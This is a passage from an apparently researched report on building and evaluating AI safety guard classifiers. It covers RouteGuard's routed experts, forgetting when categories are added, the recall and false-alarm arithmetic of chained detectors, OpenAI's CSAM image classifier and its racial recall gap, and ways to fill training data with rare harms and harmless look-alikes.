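| Held-out sources: Qwen3Guard 4B, single model | 46.43 | 20.55 | 34.59 |
| Held-out sources: Llama Guard 3 8B, single model | 66.11 | 28.93 | 46.38 |
| Held-out sources: RouteGuard 4B | 66.05 | 31.01 | 53.08 |
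| Held-out sources: RouteGuard 8B | 66.33 | 30.37 | 53.00 |

On familiar sources, RouteGuard led the best single model by less than half a point on every measure. Fine-tuning made a much bigger difference than routing. Before fine-tuning, the same eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had a macro F1 of 26.63, partly because it hadn't been trained on these 15 categories.

On the held-out sources, RouteGuard was clearly better than Llama Guard 3 at naming categories, with a micro F1 almost seven points higher. But the two models were about equally good at separating safe from unsafe content. An operator who only needs to block or pass messages would gain little from RouteGuard, while one who sends different harms to different teams might gain more.

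The category scores use only conversations that are truly unsafe, so an expert's category F1 doesn't fall when it wrongly flags harmless ones. Those mistakes do count in the first column of the table.

Results for each domain are more varied. In the table below, each cell gives the macro F1 of the specialised expert, followed by that of a single model of the same size:

| Domain | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
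|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.4 / 80.6 | 94.9 / 81.6 | 93.6 / 83.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.7 / 80.6 | 83.3 / 81.4 | 83.7 / 81.4 |
| Physical harm | 78.6 / 73.1 | 80.8 / 78.2 | 80.3 / 78.3 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.5 / 82.6 | 81.8 / 82.9 | 83.3 / 82.8 |
| Social risks | 70.7 / 68.9 | 70.7 / 73.5 | 71.8 / 74.2 |

The experts outperform the single models in 11 of the 15 comparisons, and by a wide margin on agent safety. The single models do better on social risks at the two larger sizes. That domain includes hate speech and harassment, the category with the most examples, so the larger single models may have benefited from what the domain's categories have in common.

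### Does this show task interference?

The overall margins on familiar sources are too small to show much. RouteGuard was 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on a test of about 5,160 conversations, a difference of about ten conversations. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Mo and colleagues report no confidence intervals or repeated training runs for these results.

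Macro F1 is even less stable. A seven-point rise in one of the 15 categories is enough to produce the whole 0.45-point gap. GuardZoo has just 70 conversations labelled only as child abuse, so the test set would be expected to contain at most about 14 of them, plus some that also have other labels. Different answers on one or two of these conversations could noticeably change the average.

RouteGuard also has more parameters than the models it beats. The smallest version has six models of 0.6 billion parameters, or 3.6 billion in total. It scores 67.76 in macro F1 on familiar sources, and a single Qwen3Guard with four billion parameters scores 69.93. The middle version has about seven billion parameters and scores 70.24, just below the single eight-billion-parameter model. If total size is the fair basis for comparison, the advantage of specialisation on familiar sources disappears. (A system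 with a router may still need less computation than its total size suggests, since it doesn't use every expert each time.)

Mo and colleagues also tried a version where all five experts covered all 15 categories and differed only in the random seed used in training. This version slightly beat RouteGuard on macro F1 when a small router chose two experts at a time, but RouteGuard did better with a four-billion-parameter router. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having several models to choose from, whether or not they specialise.

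The held-out results are the best evidence for RouteGuard, but it isn't clear that interference from shared parameters explains them. A single Qwen3Guard did far worse than RouteGuard on unfamiliar sources, even though both are built from the same family of models. If sharing parameters were the cause, the performance of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma should also have collapsed when they were fine-tuned as single models, but it didn't. The problem may be specific to how Qwen3Guard responds to fine-tuning.

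Interference looks most plausible in agent safety, where the gap is 13.7 points for the smallest models and 10.5 for the largest. But much of this material consists of logs of an agent's tool use, which look very different from ordinary chat. If the domain scores also count only unsafe conversations, an expert could do well partly by recognising the format. A difference in format is still a reason to consider a separate guard, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether hate speech and self-harm each need one.

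A better test would train single-category and multi-category models of equal total size, several times each, on the same examples. It would also include a single model that answers a separate question for each domain, as ShieldGemma does for each policy. If that model matched the single-category models, the problem would come from asking about all the categories at once rather than from sharing parameters.

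### Forgetting when a category is added

Adding a category later creates a related problem. If a builder trains an existing guard only on examples of the new harm, it can get worse at the old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. One way to measure it is backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks by the end of training. With aⱼ,ᵢ as the accuracy on task i after training on task j, and T tasks in all:

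backward transfer = [Σ (a_T,ᵢ − aᵢ,ᵢ)] / (T − 1), summed over every task i before the last

A negative value means that the model has forgotten something. The forgetting measure instead compares each task's final accuracy with its peak.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies both measures to language models trained on one task after another. With ordinary training, Qwen3 had a backward transfer of −18.5%. Training on medical questions alone cut its accuracy on school mathematics by 32.5 points. When the researchers selected training examples by their gradients (roughly, how strongly each example would change the model), backward transfer improved to −4.3%. These models weren't guards, but the results show that training on a new task can greatly reduce performance on earlier ones, and that the choice of training data can prevent most of that loss.

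Mo and colleagues simulated the problem by introducing their five domains one at a time. Single guards fine-tuned on each new domain in turn got worse at naming categories. For RouteGuard, they trained a new expert each time, left the old ones unchanged and updated the router. RouteGuard kept more of its earlier performance, but the router's updates used 20% of the data from all the domains, including the old ones. As described, the single guards' training included no data from earlier domains. A fair comparison would mix some in.

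RouteGuard also requires the operator to retest the whole system on the old categories after every update. An unchanged expert still classifies the messages it receives as it did before, but the new router may stop sending it the right ones.

Forgetting may also affect commercial guards from one version to the next. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn of this "risk forgetting" in *Poly-Guard*, where they tested four versions of Llama Guard on 23 categories taken from Instagram's policies. Average F1 rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth, and the score for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But the score for hate speech peaked at 0.777 in the third version and fell to 0.734 in the fourth.

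The same results include larger drops. On violations of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, recall fell from 60.2% with Llama Guard 2 to 3.4% with Llama Guard 4. An operator who upgraded without testing could have lost nearly all detection of these violations. But Meta also changed the underlying model, the training data and the policy between versions, so the added categories may not have caused the drop.

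A builder can avoid most forgetting with a single model. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard to handle new kinds of input, such as logs of an agent's actions. They started from 1,000 cases in public safety datasets and rewrote each in several formats, including a conversation and an agent log. They penalised the model for wrong answers, as is usual, and also for representing versions of the same case differently. Without the second penalty, average F1 on the new benchmarks was 20.5 points lower.

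Across eight tests of ordinary requests and replies, the retrained guard lost only 0.35 points of F1 on average. On three benchmarks with new formats or policies, it compared with specialised guards as follows:

| Guard | Agent logs (ATBench) | Policy violations (PolicyGuardBench) | User-defined policies (DynaBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, for agent logs | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard, for policy violations | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
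| UniGuard, for all formats | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

PolicyGuard beats UniGuard by almost 23 points on the benchmark it was made for, but hardly works on agent logs. A specialised guard is therefore risky if the operator can't be sure what content will reach it. These benchmarks vary the form of the input more than the type of harm, so they don't directly show whether harm categories interfere with one another.

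### Adding expert knowledge to a broad guard

Operators in specialised fields face a similar choice. "List methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations" sounds harmless to someone who doesn't know that a haircut, in finance, is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk. The request is for ways to hide that risk. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter guard to recognise such cases in finance, medicine and law.

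ExpGuard is a broad guard trained with a lot of specialist data. Its developers gathered 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts around them. Three other language models assigned each example a category, and the developers kept it only if at least two chose the same one. About 35% of the 56,653 training examples concern the three fields. The rest are general, including real conversations with chatbots and prompts that people wrote for earlier safety datasets.

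On Choi and colleagues' test of 2,275 specialist items, ExpGuard had an F1 of 93.3% on prompts and 92.7% on responses. WildGuard, a broad guard of the same size, had 84.4% and 77.4%. OpenAI's moderation service, whose categories don't cover most financial or legal misconduct, scored below 1% on both.

The researchers also retrained ExpGuard with parts of its data removed:

| Training data | Specialist prompts | Specialist responses | Public benchmarks, prompts | Public benchmarks, responses |
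|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.3 | 92.7 | 85.7 | 78.5 |
| Without specialist data | 85.3 | 92.0 | 85.1 | 77.9 |
| Without real conversations | 93.2 | 92.3 | 84.1 | 77.9 |
| Without human-written data | 93.4 | 92.3 | 81.3 | 73.9 |

The specialist data improved F1 by eight points on prompts but by less than one on responses, so most of ExpGuard's 15-point lead over WildGuard on responses must come from something else. Harm is often plainer in a response than in the prompt, so a guard may need less technical knowledge to judge the response.

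At least for these categories and this amount of data, adding the specialist data also slightly improved the scores on public benchmarks, whereas task interference would be expected to lower them. Removing either kind of general data hardly changed the specialist scores, so a guard trained only on finance, medicine and law might not do much better in those fields. Choi and colleagues didn't train such a guard, so they can't rule out that it would.

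The specialist scores may be optimistic, because the same process generated the training and test examples. Experts checked the labels only for finance, and they agreed closely with the language models (Cohen's kappa was 0.89 for prompts, where 1 is perfect agreement). Some labels depend on the policy. For example, the researchers count a question about risk-free profits from arbitrage betting as harmful, while noting that the practice isn't always illegal. Even so, the results are a good reason to try adding specialist data to a broad guard before building a separate one.

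### The arithmetic of parallel detectors and routers

False alarms add up across separate guards just as they do across the categories of one broad guard. For ten guards that each wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless messages, with independent errors, the combined rate is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If ten guards each wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless messages and their errors are independent, a platform with 999,000 harmless messages would get about 48,800 false alarms, compared with about 5,000 from a single guard. The combined rate could be as low as 0.5% if all ten guards made mistakes on the same messages, or as high as 5% if their mistakes never overlapped. To keep the total at 0.5% with independent errors, each guard would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%, which would usually mean raising the thresholds and missing more harm.

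A router reduces false alarms because a harmless message must get past both the router and an expert to be flagged. If the router sends 5% of harmless messages to an expert and the expert wrongly flags 10% of those, the combined false-alarm rate is only 0.5%. But the router also adds a place where the system can miss harm:

overall recall = router's recall × expert's recall on the messages it receives

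If the router and the experts each have 95% recall, the system's recall is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Out of 1,000 harmful messages, the router fails to pass on 50, and the experts miss about 48 of the remaining 950. A broad guard with 92% recall would miss fewer (80), even though each expert has higher recall.

The two stages may find the same messages hard. If the router fails only on messages that the experts would have missed anyway, overall recall stays at 95%. If the two fail on completely different messages, it falls to 90%. An operator needs to test the whole chain, since the scores of its parts don't determine the result. (Two guards that both check every message for the same harm work differently, because one can catch what the other misses.)

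Operators can limit this loss by setting the router to flag more messages. If the router has 99% recall and the experts have 95%, the system catches about 94% of harmful messages. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes using high-recall classifiers for biology and self-harm to select what the company's reasoning model reviews.

### Criteria for the choice

If a broad guard performs poorly on one category, the operator can first add training data for that category, then train a specialised guard on the same data and compare the two guards' recall at the same false-alarm rate. The specialised guard's recall has to be enough higher to justify the extra work. Several practical considerations affect how large the gain must be, and some can decide the choice without a test.

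The amount of data matters most at the start. A few dozen examples give a specialised guard little to learn from, so it is better to use a broad guard that covers related categories or a model that reads a written policy. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard, a model of the second kind, for developers who don't have enough examples to train a good classifier for each risk. Thousands of examples make a specialised guard realistic, but they could also improve the broad one.

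A broad guard that scores each category separately can still give a severe harm its own threshold, test set and reviewers, which such harms often need. The stronger reason for a separate guard is that it stays the same until someone decides to change it. If the operator retrains a broad guard every month, its detection of a severe harm could get worse without anyone noticing.

The law may restrict who can train on the data. Most companies can't lawfully collect images of child sexual abuse, so they can't add them to a broad guard's training set. They usually rely on a separate detector from a specialist organisation such as the nonprofit Thorn. Hospitals and banks may also be unable to share records with an outside developer, but they could train a small guard on their own systems.

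Each additional guard that processes every message adds to the computation required. RouteGuard's experts can be small, since the 0.6-billion-parameter versions came within two points of the eight-billion-parameter ones in every domain. But its router processes every message, so the version with an eight-billion-parameter router needs at least about as much computation as a single guard of that size. Reasoning models can need even more. OpenAI says that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computation in some recent launches.

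A guard that reads its policy at run time has a clear advantage if the policy changes often. OpenAI says it can update the policy for its internal reasoning model faster than it could retrain a classifier. The company often launches new products under strict rules, then adjusts the rules as it learns about the risks. A specialised guard with a built-in policy takes longer to change, but its operator only has to retrain and retest one category. With a broad guard, the operator has to recheck all the other categories after even a small change to one definition.

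## Building and judging a detector for one severe harm: images of child sexual abuse

Images of child sexual abuse, known in the field as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), are probably the clearest case for a specialised guard. The laws that keep most developers from collecting these images for training also keep most researchers from testing finished detectors. A general guard is no replacement for a dedicated detector. *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI's guide for developers, says this about the company's own moderation service, whose label for sexual content involving minors works only on text.

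### Known images and new ones

Platforms usually begin with hash matching. Software computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each uploaded image and compares it with the hashes of images that specialists have already confirmed as abuse. Perceptual hashes change little when someone resizes or compresses a file, so a copy can still match. The platform needs only the matching software and a list of hashes, not the confirmed images. The lists come from bodies such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, which receive reports of abuse images.

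*Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) describes the false-positive rates of hash-matching techniques such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA as excellent, which keeps the work manageable for human moderators. But hash matching can only find images that are on a list of known images, and better matching software can't fix this. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), by ROOST, which develops free safety tools for online platforms, points out that newly created material won't match any existing hash.

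New images are also the most urgent to find. They are the most likely to show a child who is still being abused, according to *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026). To find them, a platform needs a classifier that estimates how likely a previously unseen image is to be CSAM. Many platforms use both hash matching and a classifier. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes matching hashes and running a classifier from the nonprofit Thorn on user uploads.

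### Who may use the material

*Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out what different organisations can legally do with CSAM, mainly under US law. The police and reporting hotlines such as NCMEC can hold it and train detectors on it. AI developers can get hashes but, with limited exceptions, can't view the images or train on them. A company may sometimes be allowed to extract embeddings (lists of numbers that represent an image's content) from CSAM found on its own platform. For direct access, it has to work with a hotline or the police.

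The police have the legal authority to train classifiers but may lack the money or expertise, and most companies with the expertise don't have that authority. The same restrictions affect testing. Kale and colleagues note that no standard CSAM test sets exist. Testers of other guards can write or generate difficult examples when they don't have enough real ones, but generating CSAM is illegal in the US, even for a test.

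### Training on real cases or on a proxy

A developer with a suitable partner can train a classifier on confirmed CSAM. Without one, the developer can build a proxy that combines two models trained on lawful images. *Detecting sexually explicit content* (2024) proposes such a system, in which one model estimates age and the other detects sexually explicit content. Together they sort images into CSAM, adult pornography and neutral images.

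The proxy finds an abusive image only if both models are right, so their recalls multiply. If the explicit-content model catches 90% of abusive images and the age model catches 90% of those, the proxy finds 81%. The age model will probably make many of its errors near the legal age boundary, where it can miss older teenagers and wrongly flag young-looking adults. A proxy can also flag harmless images, because it doesn't detect abuse directly. Kale and colleagues mention medical images of children as a case where the two concepts are hard to separate.

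According to François and colleagues, a classifier trained on real cases can use a broader range of indicators, so it can find abuse that doesn't fit the proxy's two signals. But it learns from what people have already found and reported, so it may do worse on material unlike past cases, which could include AI-generated images. Kale and colleagues report that NCMEC received over 440,000 reports of AI-generated material related to child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in 2023–2024. Part of that rise may come from better detection and reporting, but a training set made up mostly of older cases would contain little of this material.

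Developers can lawfully test each half of a proxy. For example, *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025) provides data for testing whether a system can detect children. But good results on ordinary photographs don't show what share of abuse images the whole proxy would catch, because those images may look quite different. François and colleagues add that an engineer comparing products usually can't find out which training route a vendor used.

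### OpenAI's classifier and its model card

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a CSAM image classifier, free to organisations it approves. It also published a model card (OpenAI, 2026), a document that describes how a model works, how its developer tested it and where it performs poorly. ROOST calls this the first model card for any CSAM classifier.

OpenAI took the first training route. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, explain that a partnership with NCMEC let the company train and evaluate the model on access-controlled data from past cases. The model card has a section on deduplication, or removing repeated images. Copies of one image often circulate widely, and if one copy is in the training data and another in the test data, the classifier can get credit for finding a "new" image that it has effectively seen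 before.

The classifier has a main signal for CSAM and a separate one for whether the material may be AI-generated. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that no other widely available classifier has a specific signal for this. Kale and colleagues warn that AI-generated images add to the volume investigators must search to identify real victims, so the second signal could help them. But if it labels a photograph of a real child as AI-generated, an investigator might wrongly give the case a lower priority. The card also describes internal signals for severe subcategories.

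OpenAI tested the classifier in two main ways. The offline evaluation used a held-out set of images with known labels, so it could measure recall directly. The card reports results for photographic and AI-generated material, and by age, race and sex. The online evaluation used images people uploaded to OpenAI's products, most of which have no known correct label.

### What the test on uploads measured

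OpenAI estimated that, on user uploads, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. It also reported that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, which follows from the first result. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, raising precision from 10% to about 19%.

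This helps reviewers, who in the example would see 420 harmless images instead of 900. But it doesn't show how many abusive images either tool missed. The comparison would look the same whether the uploads contained 125 abusive images, giving both tools a recall of 80%, or 500, giving both a recall of 20%.

The two tools may also have found different images. If only 80 of the 100 images each tool found were the same, the uploads must have contained at least 120 abusive images, and neither tool's recall could be above 83%. It would therefore be useful for any company that replaces one detector with another to publish the overlap.

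Three companies also tried the classifier before its release. Newsroom America gives one result from each:

| Partner | Result | Closest measure |
|---|---|---|
| fal, which hosts AI models that generate media | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision |
| invideo AI, which makes video software | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | A rough form of precision |
| SafetyKit, which sells moderation software | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations | Recall for one type of content |

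The first two results can't be compared directly. The 72% covers only high-confidence flags, and a company may have reasons not to ban an account even when a flag is correct. Only SafetyKit's result concerns misses. It suggests the classifier missed about one in ten of the drawn or animated cases in that test, but doesn't give a miss rate for photographs.

### Precision when abuse is very rare

Thorn's *2025 impact report* gives an idea of how rare CSAM is on ordinary platforms. Thorn's customers processed 415.3 billion files and found about 5.3 million suspected CSAM files, or roughly one in 78,000. The true prevalence could be lower, since reviewers hadn't necessarily confirmed these files, or higher, since the tools miss some.

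At a prevalence this low, precision is even lower than in the earlier example of a million messages. Suppose one image in 100,000 is abusive and a platform receives 100 million images. A classifier with 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would find 900 of the 1,000 abusive images and wrongly flag about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. ROOST says the model card explains why precision on held-out images can differ so much from precision on real traffic.

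If a platform runs hash matching first, the classifier's task is even harder, because the known images have already been removed and the rest are less likely to be abusive. A service that attracts offenders may also have a much higher prevalence of abusive images than a recipe-sharing site, so fal's 72% doesn't predict what another company will see.

False alarms are particularly serious here because a flag can lead to an account closure or a report to the authorities. OpenAI therefore gives access only to organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. Levy and Robinson describe the usual process, in which a moderator confirms that the content is illegal before the platform refers it, and the national body then reviews it again. Even so, some reports are wrong or unusable. In 2021, Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from NCMEC and referred 20,038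 to local police. Some of the others were incomplete, or investigators found they didn't involve child abuse.

### Why recall on uploads is so hard to know

To measure misses directly, reviewers would have to look for abuse among the images that the classifier passed. In the example above, the classifier missed 100 images out of the almost 100 million it passed. Reviewers would have to look at about a million images from users to expect to find one miss, and perhaps 100 million to estimate the rate well. This would greatly intrude on people's privacy, and Kale and colleagues warn that reviewing CSAM can traumatize people.

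A company could instead review the images that scored just below its threshold. It would find misses much faster, but it wouldn't find abusive images that the classifier scored very low. User reports reveal some of those, but probably not the ones that offenders share privately with each other.

The number of reports to hotlines can't fill the gap either. NCMEC received 29.4 million reports in 2021, and Levy and Robinson say that many seem to come from images that went viral, often because people shared them in disgust or as a misguided joke. So a thousand reports may concern a single image. ROOST also notes that such totals reflect how much companies detect and report, not how much abuse there is. A company's reports could double because its detector improved or because it received more abusive uploads.

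The offline test measures recall only for images like those in the test set. That set comes from past cases, so it contains abuse that somebody found. Images that existing detectors tend to miss, and that nobody reports, are less likely to be in it, so the offline recall could be higher than the recall on uploads.

### What one overall figure hides

The model card's most troubling result is that the classifier missed CSAM images tagged as showing Black children roughly two and a half to four times as often as those of other reported racial groups. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main signal flagged about 61.3% of the images of Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. It therefore missed about 39% of the images of Black children and 10% to 16% of the others.

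A single recall figure can hide a gap of this size because it is an average weighted by how many images each group has:

overall recall = Σ (group's share of abusive images × recall for that group)

Suppose 5% of the abusive images in a test set are tagged as Black, and recall is 61.3% on those images and 88% on the rest. Overall recall is then 86.7%, which doesn't reveal the gap. Even if the classifier missed every image tagged as Black, overall recall would still be 83.6%. A small improvement for the largest group could also offset a serious decline for a small one, so an operator who tracks only overall recall after each update might not notice the decline.

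The card reports weaker results for some racial groups and, according to ROOST, for images of the youngest children. ROOST also says that OpenAI hasn't tested the classifier on video. Separate figures for age and race don't show how well the classifier works for a child who belongs to both an age group and a racial group with weak results.

The cause of the racial gap is unclear. The training data may contain too few images of Black children, but the groups in the test set could also differ in image quality, the children's ages or the share of AI-generated material. Comparing images that are similar in these respects would help separate the explanations. Rodriguez and colleagues add that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance. They also say that the gap puts Black children at greater risk in practice if the test set reflects real-world conditions.

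The problem is probably not unique to OpenAI. Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind* describes University of Bristol research that found existing CSAM detectors often perform worse for victims from underrepresented backgrounds.

### Credit, pressure and independent tests

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the model card advances child safety. They credit OpenAI with revealing the gap and say it should now investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement. Because other developers don't publish such figures, nobody can tell whether their classifiers do better. A buyer could easily make the mistake of preferring a vendor that has published no results.

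The assessment isn't entirely independent. One of its writers, Camille François, is the founding president of ROOST, which built OpenAI's classifier into its own review tool for the launch. She had also campaigned for model cards before OpenAI published one. But the argument for disclosure doesn't depend much on who makes it. If operators see only the average recall, they won't know to add other safeguards for a group where it is 61%.

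François and colleagues earlier answered the objection that publishing weaknesses helps offenders. They argue that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that platforms should use several layers of protection so that one failure doesn't defeat them all. Broad error rates also seem much more useful to the people running a detector than to someone trying to get one image past it.

OpenAI still chose the tests and reported the results itself, and its card calls for shared, independent benchmarks. Few precedents exist. *Towards a framework for evaluating CSAM prevention and detection* describes a British evaluation of five prototype tools as the first independent, public one of its kind. François and colleagues propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC keep a verified set of images on a closed server. Developers would submit their classifiers and get back results for each type of content and demographic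 group, without access to the images. Buyers could then compare products on the same test. The server would still contain only abuse that somebody had found, so its operators would have to keep adding new cases, especially those that detectors missed and that user reports or police investigations later uncovered.

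## Representing edge cases in the training data

Guards learn from labelled examples, and ordinary traffic contains few of the hardest cases. If a subtype of harm makes up 1 in 10,000 messages, a random sample of 50,000 will contain about five. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid human annotators about 8 cents per label for short TikTok comments. At that price, labelling the sample would cost about $4,150, or $830 for each harmful example.

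They paid about a tenth of a cent per label for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, which would bring the cost down to about $54. But if the model wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, the five real examples would be mixed in with about 500 false ones. People could check all of those for about $42, so a language model can be a cheap first filter if it can detect the harm, which it might not do when the harm is subtle.

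### Letting the guard choose what people label

In active learning, the current version of a guard helps choose which messages people label next. Markov and colleagues improved OpenAI's classifier this way. They took a large random batch of real messages, masked personal information and scored every message with the latest classifier. They then chose messages for labelling in three ways:

- at random, so that part of the training data still resembled ordinary traffic;
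- from messages that scored above a threshold for some category, which were likely to be harmful;
- from messages that scored closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

They also weighted each group of similar messages by the square root of its size so that large groups wouldn't dominate. A group 100 times larger than another got only 10 times the weight.

To measure the benefit, they trained one classifier with active learning and another with random sampling. Both started from 6,000 public examples. In each of three rounds, the researchers scored 500,000 real messages and added about 2,000 of them, with labels, to the training data. The two methods found very different amounts of harm:

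| Category | Share of random sample | Share of active-learning sample |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 3.4% | about 40% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |

At these rates, a batch of 2,000 contains about two examples of self-harm with random sampling and 37 with active learning. The classifier trained with active learning improved more in every category, and Markov and colleagues report gains of up to tenfold for rare categories. A tenfold gain is easier to reach when the starting score is near zero, and they ran each method only once, but the difference in the number of examples found is too large to be luck.

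Hakimi and colleagues, however, found that none of the four active learning methods they tried reliably beat random sampling. They trained classifiers to find hostility towards immigrants in German comments, starting with 30 labelled comments and adding 50 in each of ten rounds. Two methods selected comments the classifier was uncertain about, and two selected for variety. But the team had already used a language model to reduce 277,902 comments to the 25,974 that concerned immigration, and about 22% of those were hostile. A random sample of 500 from that pool would include about 110 hostile comments. Because the filter had already made hostile comments easy to find, the two results don't conflict.

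Active learning also tends to miss the same violations that the guard misses. If the guard gives a politely worded threat a score of 0.02, the message is neither a likely violation nor an uncertain case, so only the random part of the sample can include it. Builders who worry about such threats have to look for them in other ways, such as reading user reports.

### Writing examples that traffic doesn't supply

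When a search finds too few examples, a language model can write more. Markov and colleagues filled templates with random details and gave them to GPT-3. One template asked for a forum post about self-harm, narrated by a teenage friend. The post had to mention a camera and avoid the phrase "self-harm". The random details made the examples more varied, and banning the phrase forced the classifier to learn other signs of self-harm.

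They compared classifiers trained on three sets of data, each of which included the one before. The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve on real OpenAI traffic:

| Training data | Hate | Self-harm | Extremely graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.063 | 0.165 |
| Plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.086 | 0.093 |
| Plus 60,000 labelled real messages | 0.843 | 0.621 | 0.443 |

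The synthetic examples helped with hate, barely helped with self-harm and lowered the score for graphic violence. Real messages helped far more. They came from the same traffic as the test, which gave them an advantage, but the classifier also had to handle that traffic in practice. In another experiment, the researchers added synthetic examples amounting to twice the size of their labelled dataset, without checking the labels, and performance fell.

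Developers of some newer guards generate training examples from a written policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, describes a guard that checks user requests. Its training data starts from 46 policy files with 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful subcategory has a list of words that harmful and legitimate requests share, and a list of the legitimate uses that are easiest to confuse with the harm. For arson, the words include "accelerant" and "pour pattern", and the legitimate uses include fire investigation. A language model then writes requests for each subcategory as direct questions, role play or hypotheticals, at different levels of detail. Because every subcategory has its own target number of examples, a harm that is rare in traffic can still be well represented in training.

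The smaller, 0.8-billion-parameter version of the guard averaged 90.9% F1 over seven benchmarks, with a false-alarm rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5%. Its developers reviewed the remaining failures and attributed most of the apparent misses to wrong labels in the benchmarks. These averages reflect the whole method, so they don't show how much the policy-based examples contributed.

Harmful replies are hard to generate for training data because models with safety training usually refuse to write them. In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) got around this by fine-tuning separate language models for each of four severity levels on small sets of harmful replies. They then trained an initial guard model, found generated replies that it wrongly passed, and substituted these for easier replies in the training data, keeping the number of examples the same. Average F1 on three public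 tests of replies rose from 82.1% to 84.1%, and the detection rate on their own test rose from 75.9% to 79.2%.

Some of the generated replies were harmless, so the researchers reversed a swap if their first guard and two others all classified the reply as safe. This removes wrongly labelled examples, but it also removes any harmful reply that all three guards miss, and those may be the most useful to train on.

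### Harmless look-alikes

If a word appears mostly in harmful examples, a guard may learn to flag the word. Markov and colleagues found that their classifier could label the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hate. They suspect this happened because 17 of the 21 training examples containing the phrase were hateful.

Harmless look-alikes use the vocabulary of harmful content innocently. To correct their classifier, Markov and colleagues wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with a demographic group or an object such as "black blanket". The classifier then had to learn that neither a group's name nor a negative word was enough to make a sentence hateful. They credit this contrast with raising the hate score from 0.417 to 0.551 in the table above.

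For *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write look-alikes, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, based on ten patterns, including figurative language and words with two meanings. They wanted questions like "How to kill a Python process?" They later retrained their guard without any of the synthetic prompts that made direct requests. Average F1 on public tests of prompts fell from 86.1% to 83.6%, but on their own test it rose from 88.9% to 89.8%. This change removed harmful prompts along with the look-alikes, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the look-alikes.

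Look-alikes make up 48% of the 1.26 million examples in the HaloGuard 1.0 data, harmful requests make up 35%, and everyday requests on subjects such as programming and creative writing make up the other 17%. The developers include both kinds of harmless request because they expect them to prevent different false alarms. Look-alikes should keep the guard model from flagging a question about detecting arson, and everyday requests should keep it from flagging a question about a recipe.

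### Pairs in which a small change flips the label

A contrastive pair consists of a harmful example and a harmless one that are otherwise as similar as possible. The guard model can classify both correctly only if it detects the difference between them.

What a guard learns from a pair of harmful and harmless prompts depends on which words they share. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives the example of "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". This pair teaches the guard that "make" is harmless, but a guard that flags every mention of a bomb would still classify both prompts correctly. The pairs in *HaloGuard 1.0* keep the dangerous vocabulary and change the intent. For example, a request for help using an accelerant to burn down a building might be paired with one about detecting an accelerant after a fire. The language model writes both prompts at once,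 imitating the length and tone of the same real prompt, so that differences in style don't reveal the label.

When training a guard to judge replies, the builder can keep the request fixed and vary the reply. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) includes a pair of replies to one request. The first gives the illegal instructions the user asked for, while the second refuses and offers advice on protecting belongings in crowded places. A guard that looked only at the request would give both replies the same label.

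The training pairs for *Shieldstral* instead keep the text fixed and change the question. Because a text breaks few policies, this method produces far more "no" than "yes" answers, so the developers had to rebalance the data.

The idea also works for images. *SafetyPairs* (2025) uses image-editing models to change only the feature that makes a picture unsafe. The researchers checked more than 1,500 of the resulting pairs by hand and report that the pairs helped small guards learn more from a limited number of examples.

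### Labels that record disagreement

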